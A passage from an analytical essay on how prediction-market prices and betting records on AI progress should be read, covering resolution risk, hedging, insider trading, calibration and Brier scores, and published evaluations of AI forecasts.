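To work out her belief from her price, the observer has to guess her doubts about the ruling. If he assumes the ruling is sure to be right, he will read her 56 cents as a 56% belief in the release. If he thinks a real release has a 90% chance of counting, he gets 62%. He recovers her 80% only if he guesses her own figures of 70% and 2%.

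Loose wording distorts the price in the other direction. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening. The judge would certainly rule Yes if it happened, but would also rule Yes in 20% of the cases where it didn't. A contract that pays $1 on a Yes ruling is then worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24 cents, nearly five times the 5 cents it would be worth if the judge made no mistakes.

Traders can sometimes see resolution risk on its own, because once everyone knows that the event has happened, the price depends only on the expected ruling. A contract on "Claude 5" could therefore trade close to a dollar once Claude Fable 5 was out, while Polymarket's contract on the mathematics Olympiad traded near zero despite two gold-medal scores. Bettors call someone who loses "an otherwise-prescient bet" on a technicality a "rulescuck", according to Astral Codex Ten.

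### Long waits and small crowds

Traders also want compensation for waiting. The parties to the growth bet may not know who has won until 2034. Suppose an exchange listed their question with seven years to run. A trader gives the leap in output a 20% chance and could earn 4% a year elsewhere, which would turn a dollar into about $1.32 by the end. She should pay no more than 0.20 ÷ 1.32, or 15 cents, for Yes. By the same reasoning, she should pay no more than 61 cents for No, so she should buy it only when Yes costs at least 39 cents.

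A trader who thinks the probability is 20% does better to keep her money out of the market at any price between 15 and 39 cents. Even if every trader agreed on 20%, the price could stay at 35 cents because none of them would have a financial reason to correct it. An exchange can narrow this range by paying interest on open positions.

Prices for the same event can also stay different on two exchanges because traders have to wait for their money. When The Information reported odds of 11% to 15% on OpenAI announcing AGI within the next calendar year, a trader might have been able to buy Yes for 11 cents on one exchange and No for 85 cents on the other. If both exchanges later ruled the same way, one of the contracts would pay $1, a profit of 4 cents on the 96 spent. That is a 4.2% return for about a year's wait, hardly more than a savings account might pay. The trader could also lose both bets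 if the exchanges interpreted OpenAI's announcement differently.

An exchange might close before it can pay. In November 2026 Kalshi was fighting a proposed court order in New York, where it has its headquarters, that would bar it from running an unlicensed gambling business "within or from New York". Kalshi's lawyer told the court that the order would close the exchange to all its customers and "would likely force the liquidation of all open positions", according to The Block's *Kalshi faces Monday hearing on New York order* (2026). The state attorney general's office replied that it did not seek a nationwide shutdown. In a forced liquidation, someone who had paid 20 cents for Yes on an event in 2030 might get only 12 cents back, even if the event later happened.

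Long-term questions about AI also tend to attract few traders. The 25% on Manifold's bubble question came from 59 people who had traded about 7,500 mana in total, less than the site gives to eight new users. One stubborn user could keep such a price wrong for weeks. Astral Codex Ten says that important questions are often distant, conditional or hard to resolve. It adds that these problems may have solutions, but that exchanges have little reason to look for them while sports bets bring in so much money.

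Traders lose little by betting play money carelessly, so they have less reason to correct a bad price. Play money does remove one distortion, because nobody uses it to insure against real losses.

### When a dollar is worth more or less

With real money, people do buy insurance. Suppose an engineer at an AI start-up thinks a crash has a 10% chance. In a crash she would lose her job, so a dollar would be worth twice as much to her then as it is now. If a dollar is worth k times as much when the event happens, and the event has probability p, the highest price she should pay is

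pk ÷ (pk + 1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and k = 2, that is 18 cents. She would therefore accept Remmelt's side of the crash bet at 16.7%, even though she thinks a crash is 10% likely. The rule that odds bound beliefs fails for anyone who is hedging (betting to offset a loss they would suffer elsewhere).

Companies hedge in the same way. The data company Dune reports that CME Group, an exchange operator, and a pricing firm planned to launch futures on AI chip rents in October, subject to regulatory review, so that AI developers could protect themselves against rising computing costs. A developer may buy such a contract while expecting rents to stay flat, because it couldn't afford a rise. Remmelt invited people to bet against him "to hedge the community" against a crash. Anyone who accepted would have to pay him if a crash came, presumably when projects like his were short of funds, and might accept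 without being confident of winning.

The growth bet has the opposite problem. If AI makes everyone much richer, an extra dollar will matter less. Someone who gives the leap a 30% chance, but expects a dollar to be worth only a quarter as much if it comes, should pay no more than 9.7 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does. She would turn down MacAskill's side at 20%, even though she thinks the leap is more likely than that.

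Human extinction is the extreme case, because k is then zero and so is the price. A person who thought AI had a 90% chance of killing everyone by 2030 would pay nothing for a contract on it. She might even sell one, since she would never have to pay out. A low price on such a contract is therefore no evidence that traders think the risk is low. The same is true of a contract on AI producing such abundance that money has no use.

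Someone who bets that AI will end the world cannot collect after winning, so when Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017, Caplan paid in advance. Caplan, who doubted that AI would end the world, gave Yudkowsky $100 at once. If unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would break even at a 50% chance of doom. But he has the use of $100 for about thirteen years. If he could invest it at 2% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $129, and he would break even at a 35% chance of doom. Caplan's return, if he is sure of being repaid, is 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who expected the world to carry on as usual might borrow from a friend at that rate if his credit card charged more. Because the bet looks exactly like a loan, one can infer little about Yudkowsky's belief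 from its terms without also knowing that he didn't need the cash.

Prepayment also requires trust. Caplan has to rely on a man who expects never to have to repay him, which is tolerable for $100 but would be reckless for $1 million. Ordinary bettors face a smaller risk of not being paid, which is presumably why Remmelt asked for proof of funds. If there were a 20% chance that his opponent couldn't pay after a crash, Remmelt's break-even point would rise from 16.7% to 20%.

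### What a refusal shows

Sincere people have plenty of reasons to refuse a bet, although Tabarrok's argument that a bet costs a bluffer more than a sincere person suggests that those who refuse may not mean what they say. Scott Alexander turned down Freddie deBoer's three-year deadline because he expected the large effects of AI to come later, and he named a date he would accept. Gary Marcus stayed out of the bet on image generators because he thought it was a bad test. A person offered a bet by an eager stranger may also reasonably wonder whether the stranger knows something they don't.

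Suppose, for illustration, that sincere people accept 40% of the bets that others offer them and bluffers accept 5%. An observer who starts with a 50% chance that a pundit is sincere should raise it to 89% if the pundit accepts a bet, but lower it only to 39% if the pundit refuses. Refusal is weaker evidence than acceptance because most sincere people also refuse, whereas bluffers rarely accept.

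A pundit's refusal to bet should count for more if he could choose the condition and the date, and if the other side offered to pay in advance where catastrophe would prevent collection. Even then, he might refuse because he is short of money or dislikes gambling. Acceptance is also weaker evidence than one would infer from these numbers when the stakes are small and the publicity is large. Marcus and Brundage say they want to contribute to public discussion rather than make money.

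### Traders who already know

Some people who bet on AI have seen the launch schedule and don't need to estimate anything. OpenAI fired an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to an internal message from Fidji Simo, its head of applications. The message appeared in a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so it isn't public whether the trades concerned a model's release.

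The evidence about releases themselves is circumstantial. A financial data firm, Unusual Whales, flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. In the 40 hours before OpenAI unveiled its browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. The Information found four accounts that together made over $13,000 by betting on a new OpenAI model shortly before GPT-5.2 came out. Some of these people may have been lucky or read public hints well, but the browser case is the hardest to explain without a leak, because 13 strangers would rarely open accounts in the same two days to make the same bet.

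In May 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. It alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket using confidential data and made about $1.2 million. The bets were on which people would appear in Google's list of the year's top searches, not on AI models. He hasn't been convicted, and in September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

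Google said that Spagnuolo had used a tool available to all its employees and had seriously breached its policies, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* (2026). OpenAI forbids employees to use its confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets, and The Information reports that more companies are extending their stock-trading rules to cover these markets. National Law Review's *Keeping Tabs* says the Google case leaves open whether breaking a confidentiality policy is enough on its own to make a trader liable. It lists product plans among the kinds of commercial information that could matter to a contract, and a model's release date is part of a product plan.

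Exchanges have not always objected to insider trading. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, told Axios it was "cool" that his site gave people a financial incentive to divulge information, and said in a television interview that traders having an edge was a good thing. Polymarket now says it prohibits insider trading, as does Kalshi, which has banned two people for it. Gizmodo suspects the platforms have changed their position partly to attract corporate partners.

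Coplan's argument is sound as far as it goes. Suppose ordinary traders think a model has a 30% chance of coming out this week. One order in five comes from an insider who knows the answer, and the other orders are equally likely to be for Yes or No. If the model is coming, 60% of orders will be for Yes, and if it isn't, 40% will be. An order for Yes should therefore raise the estimate to

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 39%,

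and an order for No should lower it to 22%. On average, the price moves towards the truth.

The other traders pay for this, because anyone who offers to trade with strangers must now charge at least 39 cents for Yes and pay no more than 22 cents for it, or lose money to the insiders on average. An honest trader who thinks Yes is worth 30 cents has to pay 39. If honest traders leave until half the orders come from insiders, the selling price rises to 56 cents and the buying price falls to 12.5, which drives out more honest traders. Eventually the insiders have nobody left to trade with, and the market loses their information as well.

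The information may not be valuable enough to justify the drawbacks. Bets from the 13 new accounts revealed the release date of OpenAI's browser less than two days before the company did. A trader at a laboratory might know something much more useful, such as how well an unreleased model does research, but most AI contracts are only about when a product will come out. When a release contract jumps from 30 to 95 cents the night before a launch, someone has probably learned the schedule, and the jump doesn't show that traders have changed their minds about how fast AI is advancing.

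## What a record of bets shows about calibration

Someone's forecasts are calibrated if the events she gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time, and the same holds for the other probabilities she used. Checking this takes a long record, because a single event either happens or doesn't, and either outcome is consistent with a 30% forecast.

Calibration is only one part of forecasting well. Suppose half of all questions on a site resolve Yes. A forecaster who enters 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, even if she knows nothing about the questions. She lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Accuracy, or how close the probabilities come to the outcomes overall, depends on both calibration and discrimination.

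### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, entering 50% every time scores 0.25, and entering random probabilities scores 0.33 on average.

In this invented example, four people forecast the same ten questions, five of which resolve Yes. Everyone except the first person sorts the questions into five likely events, four of which happen, and five unlikely events, one of which happens.

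| Forecaster | Probability for the likely five | Probability for the unlikely five | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| Calibrated | 80% | 20% | 0.160 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 1% | 0.196 |
| Timid | 60% | 40% | 0.200 |

The calibrated forecaster was off by 0.2 on eight questions and by 0.8 on two, so her score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16. The overconfident and timid forecasters sorted the questions as well as she did and scored worse only because of the probabilities they gave. A reader who knew their habits could correct for them by treating the overconfident forecaster's 99% and the timid forecaster's 60% as 80%. No such correction would help the undecided forecaster, whose forecasts contain no information.

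### How many questions it takes

One result is very weak evidence about calibration. Suppose a pundit's predictions come true either 90% or 50% of the time, and an observer considers the two rates equally likely. If the next prediction comes true, that favours 90% over 50% by only 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8 to 1, so the observer should now be 64% sure that the rate is 90%. A failed prediction would be stronger evidence, favouring 50% by 5 to 1. By the same arithmetic, the Olympiad gold medal favoured Yudkowsky's 16% over Christiano's 8% by 2 to 1.

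To distinguish a forecaster who says 90% and is right 90% of the time from one who says 90% and is right 80% of the time takes dozens of questions. If the 90% is honest, the share of n independent forecasts that come true will usually fall within

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ n)

of 90%, where "usually" means about 95% of the time. This margin shrinks to ten percentage points when n is about 35. Even then, a forecaster whose true rate is 80% has roughly an even chance of escaping notice, since luck will put her above the line about half the time. Catching her four times out of five takes about 85 questions.

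All of this assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about AI seldom are. If progress is faster than a forecaster expects, models will beat her predictions in mathematics, programming and computer use in the same year. When Barnett looked back at his seven milestones, he found that he had made much the same mistake about trends in several of them.

If every pair of n questions has a correlation of ρ, together they carry about as much information as

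n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.3, that is 40 ÷ 12.7, or about three. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3. Someone who gets 40 such questions right may have made one good guess about the pace of AI.

Spreading the questions over time works much better. Suppose the forecaster answers four questions a year for ten years, with a correlation of 0.3 between questions in the same year and none between questions in different years. The same 40 questions are then worth about 21 independent ones. In practice, results from different years aren't fully independent, since a forecaster who misunderstands AI in 2025 may still misunderstand it in 2026. But a ten-year record would show whether she had learned anything.

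### Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus examined its own record on AI after critics said its forecasts were close to chance. Its staff scored 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, on which 2,052 people had made 10,497 forecasts. The community's combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. A second version, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result away from 50%, scored 0.182. The critics' worse figure of 0.237 came from a subset of the questions.

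Both scores are better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by entering 50% on every question. A tougher comparison would use the share of questions that resolve Yes. If that share were 30%, someone who entered 30% every time would score 0.21, almost as good as the community's 0.207. So a score of 0.207 isn't enough to show that forecasters could tell which AI questions were more likely to resolve Yes.

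The Brier score of 0.207 also doesn't prove that the Metaculus community was badly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a probability of p should expect a Brier score of p × (1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 whenever p is between roughly 30% and 70%. Metaculus ran a simulation in which questions resolved Yes exactly as often as the community had predicted, and the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus reasonably concluded that it could neither claim good calibration nor rule it out. Dividing the 64 questions into ten probability bands leaves only about six per band. The simulation also treated the questions as independent. If the correlation between them were only 0.05, they would provide about as much information as 15 independent questions.

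Metaculus also scored 88 questions with numeric or date answers by averaging the Brier scores for every possible threshold. The community scored 0.096, much better than the 0.172 from spreading probability evenly over the whole range. But one of the analysts acknowledged in the comments that the community had been overconfident on its worst AI questions. This is hard to see in the averaged score, which limits the penalty for any one miss. A logarithmic score has no limit on the penalty for a confident miss.

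The logarithmic score looks much worse for AI. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that 69 of them had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Open Philanthropy says the forecasts averaged 0.701 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, where a higher score is better. The gap could mean that the forecasters were worse at AI or that AI questions are harder, and the scores don't show which. AI questions may also attract fewer forecasters. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* found that, a quarter of the way through their lives, questions from the site's AI subdomain had a median of 12 forecasts, compared with 39 for the other questions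 it studied.

Manifold's prices lean towards Yes, according to *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, which covers the site's markets in general. Early in a market's life, the average price was about 8 percentage points higher than the share of markets that resolved Yes. The gap was still about 6 points at the midpoint and shrank to 1 near resolution. Markets with the most trading were no more accurate than the rest, and early on they were less accurate.

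Manifold's calibration depends heavily on when the price is sampled. A 95% price on the day after a launch is usually correct, but by then the launch is already public news. Prices from months earlier, when the bias was largest, are a better test of whether traders foresaw AI progress.

### What exchange data can say about technology

The real-money exchanges provide much larger samples. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examines Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026, including trades in 3,656 resolved "Tech" markets. Tech is the category closest to AI, but it also covers other subjects. The paper looks for an old pattern in betting, in which people pay too much for unlikely outcomes (longshots) and too little for likely ones (favourites).

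In the Tech category, contracts bought for less than 10 cents lost 20.7% on average when each market counted equally, while those bought for 90 cents or more gained 0.8%. The true loss on the longshots could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 36%. Weighting purchases by the money spent gave a similar longshot loss of 18.9%, but the range of uncertainty included zero.

These losses reflect only small errors in probability. A 5-cent contract that loses 20% on average pays out about 4% of the time instead of 5%. Reading the price of an unlikely AI event as its probability therefore gives a slightly high estimate, which matters much more to a trader than to someone wondering whether the event is likely.

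Correlation between contracts matters even in this dataset of 588 million trades. Polymarket groups related contracts under one event, as it did with the different deadlines for Claude 5. Across the whole site, longshots lost 6.3% when each contract counted equally but gained 4.1% when each event did. The results differ because events with many contracts, which get more weight in the first calculation, tended to have worse longshot returns. Tech averages about four contracts per event, and one event had 47, so the category's 3,656 resolved markets amount to far fewer independent tests.

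In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts up to April 2025, using prices from the last ten days of trading. Buyers of contracts priced under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, and this pattern held across a wide range of subjects. Prices were otherwise good guides to outcomes and became more accurate as closing approached.

Applying a correction from another subject to AI would be risky. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that events at the same price happened at different rates depending on the topic. On Kalshi, political events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time, while weather events at that price happened about 69% of the time. Le's six subjects don't include technology. On Polymarket, launches fall into a leftover category with celebrity news and memes.

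Calibration also depended on the time left until settlement. In nearly every subject, prices more than a month from the end tended to be too close to 50 cents. Le's average correction for that period would convert a 20-cent price to about a 14% chance and an 80-cent price to about 86%. Prices would be expected to err in this direction if traders want compensation for waiting. Many of the most interesting questions about AI take more than a month to settle.

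### Experts who were too low

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a forecasting tournament on existential risks, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some were experts in those subjects and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025, and that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

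Knowledge of the subject therefore gave no clear advantage. But the 38 questions covered several different risks, so few were about AI, and near-term accuracy may be weak evidence of accuracy on the long-term risks that the tournament was about. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes that questions due in 2030 will show how closely accuracy over a few years is related to accuracy over five to eight years (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

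Its expert panel made a more striking mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In late 2025 the institute asked AI scientists, economists, people in industry and others to predict the best score on the benchmark's hardest problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

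The benchmark's problems change each quarter, and the 33% came from a set of only 15. A reader pointed out in the comments that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts' 14% amounted to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved.

With only 15 problems, luck could matter a good deal. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would get five or more right about 5% of the time. Five correct answers are compatible with a true ability anywhere from about 15% to 58%, so GPT-5.2 might score well below 33% on the next set. This uncertainty matters a lot to anyone inferring the pace of AI from the miss, but it doesn't affect the forecast, because the question is about the best score and the institute says it will resolve to at least 33%.

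The miss fits a pattern from an earlier study, in which the institute found that both domain experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. But a low median doesn't show that everyone was wrong or that anyone was badly calibrated. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. An expert whose central guess was 14% could have given a 10% chance to a score above 33%, and outcomes that a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

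### Eleven questions about 2025

A survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, provided a better check on such uncertainty because it let people give ranges. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (AI Digest, 2025) reports that the survey collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The respondents weren't a representative sample. AI Digest recruited most of them through X and its newsletter, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

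The survey had eleven questions. Seven required a numerical answer, and for each, respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the correct number. If their ranges were calibrated, about 80% of them would contain it. The results come from Epoch AI.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
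| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

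On average, about 77% of the ranges contained the result, very close to the target. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than the number of ranges suggests, because all 906 covered only seven outcomes. If everyone had given the same range for revenue, all 111 ranges would have been right or all would have been wrong. One good or bad year for OpenAI's sales could shift the average by several points.

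The almost perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck, because it combined forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score on the benchmark jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

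In the survey, forecasters who expected human-level machines after 2030 had a slightly higher average score on the benchmark questions than those with shorter timelines, but the difference was well within the range of chance. Neither group therefore has much reason to claim that a year of benchmark results proved it right.

### Capabilities, dates and money

Asking whether forecasters are "too optimistic" about AI can mislead, because their errors can run in different directions on different questions. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster was about right on capabilities as a whole, underestimated revenue by almost half, and overestimated public concern threefold. Recording every miss as "too fast" or "too slow" and averaging them would have partly cancelled the misses on revenue and public concern, making the forecasters look better than they were on either.

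Revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year. Many respondents had extrapolated growth of two or three times, a bold forecast for almost any other industry. The survey also gave them a stale starting figure of $4.7 billion in combined revenue, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from the growth rate.

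Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress and came third in the survey, made a similar pair of errors. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, and noted that this was the reverse of the conventional wisdom. Someone who held the common view that models improve quickly on tests but become useful slowly would have expected the opposite errors.

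The capability questions partly measured how well people predicted what laboratories would publish. Several people forecast a low score on Cybench because they expected laboratories to avoid reporting that their models were good at hacking, but the laboratories published the results. A forecaster could have judged the models' skill correctly and still missed by 20 points.

The evidence on release dates is more scattered. Most of these questions ask whether a model will arrive by a deadline, so the lean towards Yes on Manifold would make traders expect launches too early. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) reports a similar lean in 41.6 million Kalshi trades, with traders betting too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No. The paper doesn't single out AI launches, though, and traders have erred in both directions on individual models. They were too confident about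 Claude Sonnet 5 in February 2026 and too doubtful about Claude 5 in June.

A forecaster's skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Release dates depend on a company's plans and sometimes on a government's orders, while revenue depends on customers. Open Philanthropy reported that in the Metaculus tournament, forecasts of benchmarks leaned in a significantly different direction from forecasts of computing power and publication counts, though the contrast with economic questions was less certain. A good record of forecasting leaderboards would be weak evidence that someone can forecast AI's effect on output per person.

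The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a new edition of the survey, again covering benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. This second year would soon allow another comparison and add a few more independent outcomes to a very short record.

### Questions that drop out of the record

Every score so far depends on someone's rulings and leaves out the questions that nobody could rule on. In the 2025 survey, for example, four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official assessment of the risks from its models.

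| Risk | Median probability of a higher level | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.160 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Yes | 0.490 |
| Models acting autonomously | 65% | Yes | 0.123 |
| Persuasion | 40% | Void | None |

OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, so AI Digest couldn't settle that question. The forecasts on the other three questions give a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from entering 50% every time. The persuasion question would have decided whether the forecasters beat that score. Their score would have been 0.233 if OpenAI had kept the category and left its level unchanged, or 0.283 if it had raised the level.

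Voids can distort a calibration record because they are probably more common when a company changes its plans, a benchmark breaks or something happens that the question's author didn't imagine. Those are the cases that test a forecaster's understanding of AI. Questions about published numbers usually get settled. Five of the survey's eleven questions were about benchmarks, where the forecasters did comparatively well. They might have done worse on a survey with more questions about effects on society.

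Unfinished questions create a different distortion. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to each of twenty events happening within five years, and ten of them happen, spread evenly over that period. After two years, four have happened and resolved Yes, but none can resolve No until the deadline. If someone scores her resolved questions then, she will look far too cautious, because events she called 50% likely happened 100% of the time, even though her full set of forecasts is perfectly calibrated.

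The exchange studies have this problem too. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe leave out markets that were still open in March 2026, and these held nearly a tenth of the money in Tech. They warn that their results for recent purchases describe markets that resolved quickly. Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI is still open, so it has not yet counted toward anybody's score.

### When a ruling looks like a bad forecast

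A database of resolved questions records only Yes or No, so it doesn't show whether a forecaster who said 90% on a question that resolved No was wrong about AI or only about how the question's wording would be interpreted. If she has made only a few forecasts, a couple of disputed rulings can change whether she appears well calibrated.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% probability to each of twenty events, and a more cautious rival gives 80% to each. Sixteen of the events clearly happen, two clearly don't, and two are disputed, perhaps because a company released the expected model under an unexpected name.

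| Ruling on the two disputed questions | Events that count as happening | Her Brier score (90%) | Rival's Brier score (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Yes | 18 of 20 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| Both void | 16 of 18 | 0.099 | 0.107 |
| Both No | 16 of 20 | 0.170 | 0.160 |

The judge's ruling changes the forecaster's record, even though her beliefs about AI are the same either way. If he rules Yes, she is perfectly calibrated and beats her rival. If he rules No, the events she called 90% likely happened 80% of the time, and her rival is both calibrated and more accurate.

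The verdict flips so easily because twenty bets are weak evidence. Eighteen successes favour a true rate of 90% over 80% by only about 2 to 1, and sixteen favour 80% by about 2.4 to 1. Someone whose events happen 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of seeing sixteen or fewer out of twenty, even if the judges make no mistakes. People still publish rankings based on records this short.

Lenient rulings distort scores as much as harsh ones. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review that grades its own predictions, had predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones "on a major leaderboard". In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked first on the Arena's web development leaderboard. The report counted this as a hit but noted that the lead was on one task, not overall. A stricter judge might have required a lead on the main leaderboard. A forecaster who had given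 the prediction 30% would receive a squared error of 0.49 under the lenient ruling and 0.09 under the strict one.

A faulty benchmark can have the same effect without any dispute. The survey's forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified and the result was 80.9%, so they appear to have been too optimistic about programming, but part of that apparent error was probably due to faulty tests, which OpenAI found in an audit of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem with sound tests would score 83.6%, plus whatever it gained by passing the faulty ones. Some models do pass faulty tests, since the models Epoch AI tested had together solved 87% of the problems.

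### Larger samples and open rulings

Defenders of these records can reply that such problems matter less as the number of questions grows, since two rulings can change the verdict on a record of twenty questions but not on one of a thousand. In Le's Kalshi data, 98.6% of contracts past their closing date had a definite answer, so voids can hardly affect the overall figures on a large exchange.

The reply is right about rare mistakes. It doesn't work for a steady rate of them. If judges reverse a fraction e of all rulings at random, events that really happen 90% of the time will appear to happen

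0.9 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × e = 90% − 80% × e

of the time. At an error rate of 2%, the measured figure is 88.4%. At 10%, it is 82%, and it stays there whether the record contains a hundred questions or a million. Most of Kalshi's contracts concern sports scores, prices and temperatures, where judges seldom err. The rate may well be higher for questions about which model counts as the next generation.

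Published reasoning helps more because it lets readers regrade the record themselves. AI Digest explained each of its resolutions, and anyone can see that the OSWorld result was later corrected from 66.3% to 72.6%. The correction raised the median forecaster's error from about 6 percentage points to nearly 13. The reader who counted the 15 problems behind GPT-5.2's score did the same kind of check.

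Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which sets forecasts by AI systems beside those of human experts, keeps annulled questions on the page so that the record is complete. Readers can see the annulment, the forecast and the reason, so they can work out what the score would have been under either answer, as with OpenAI's persuasion category. If a forecaster beats her rival under both answers, the ruling doesn't affect the comparison. If she wins under only one, she would learn more from twenty more questions with clear answers than from appealing the ruling.
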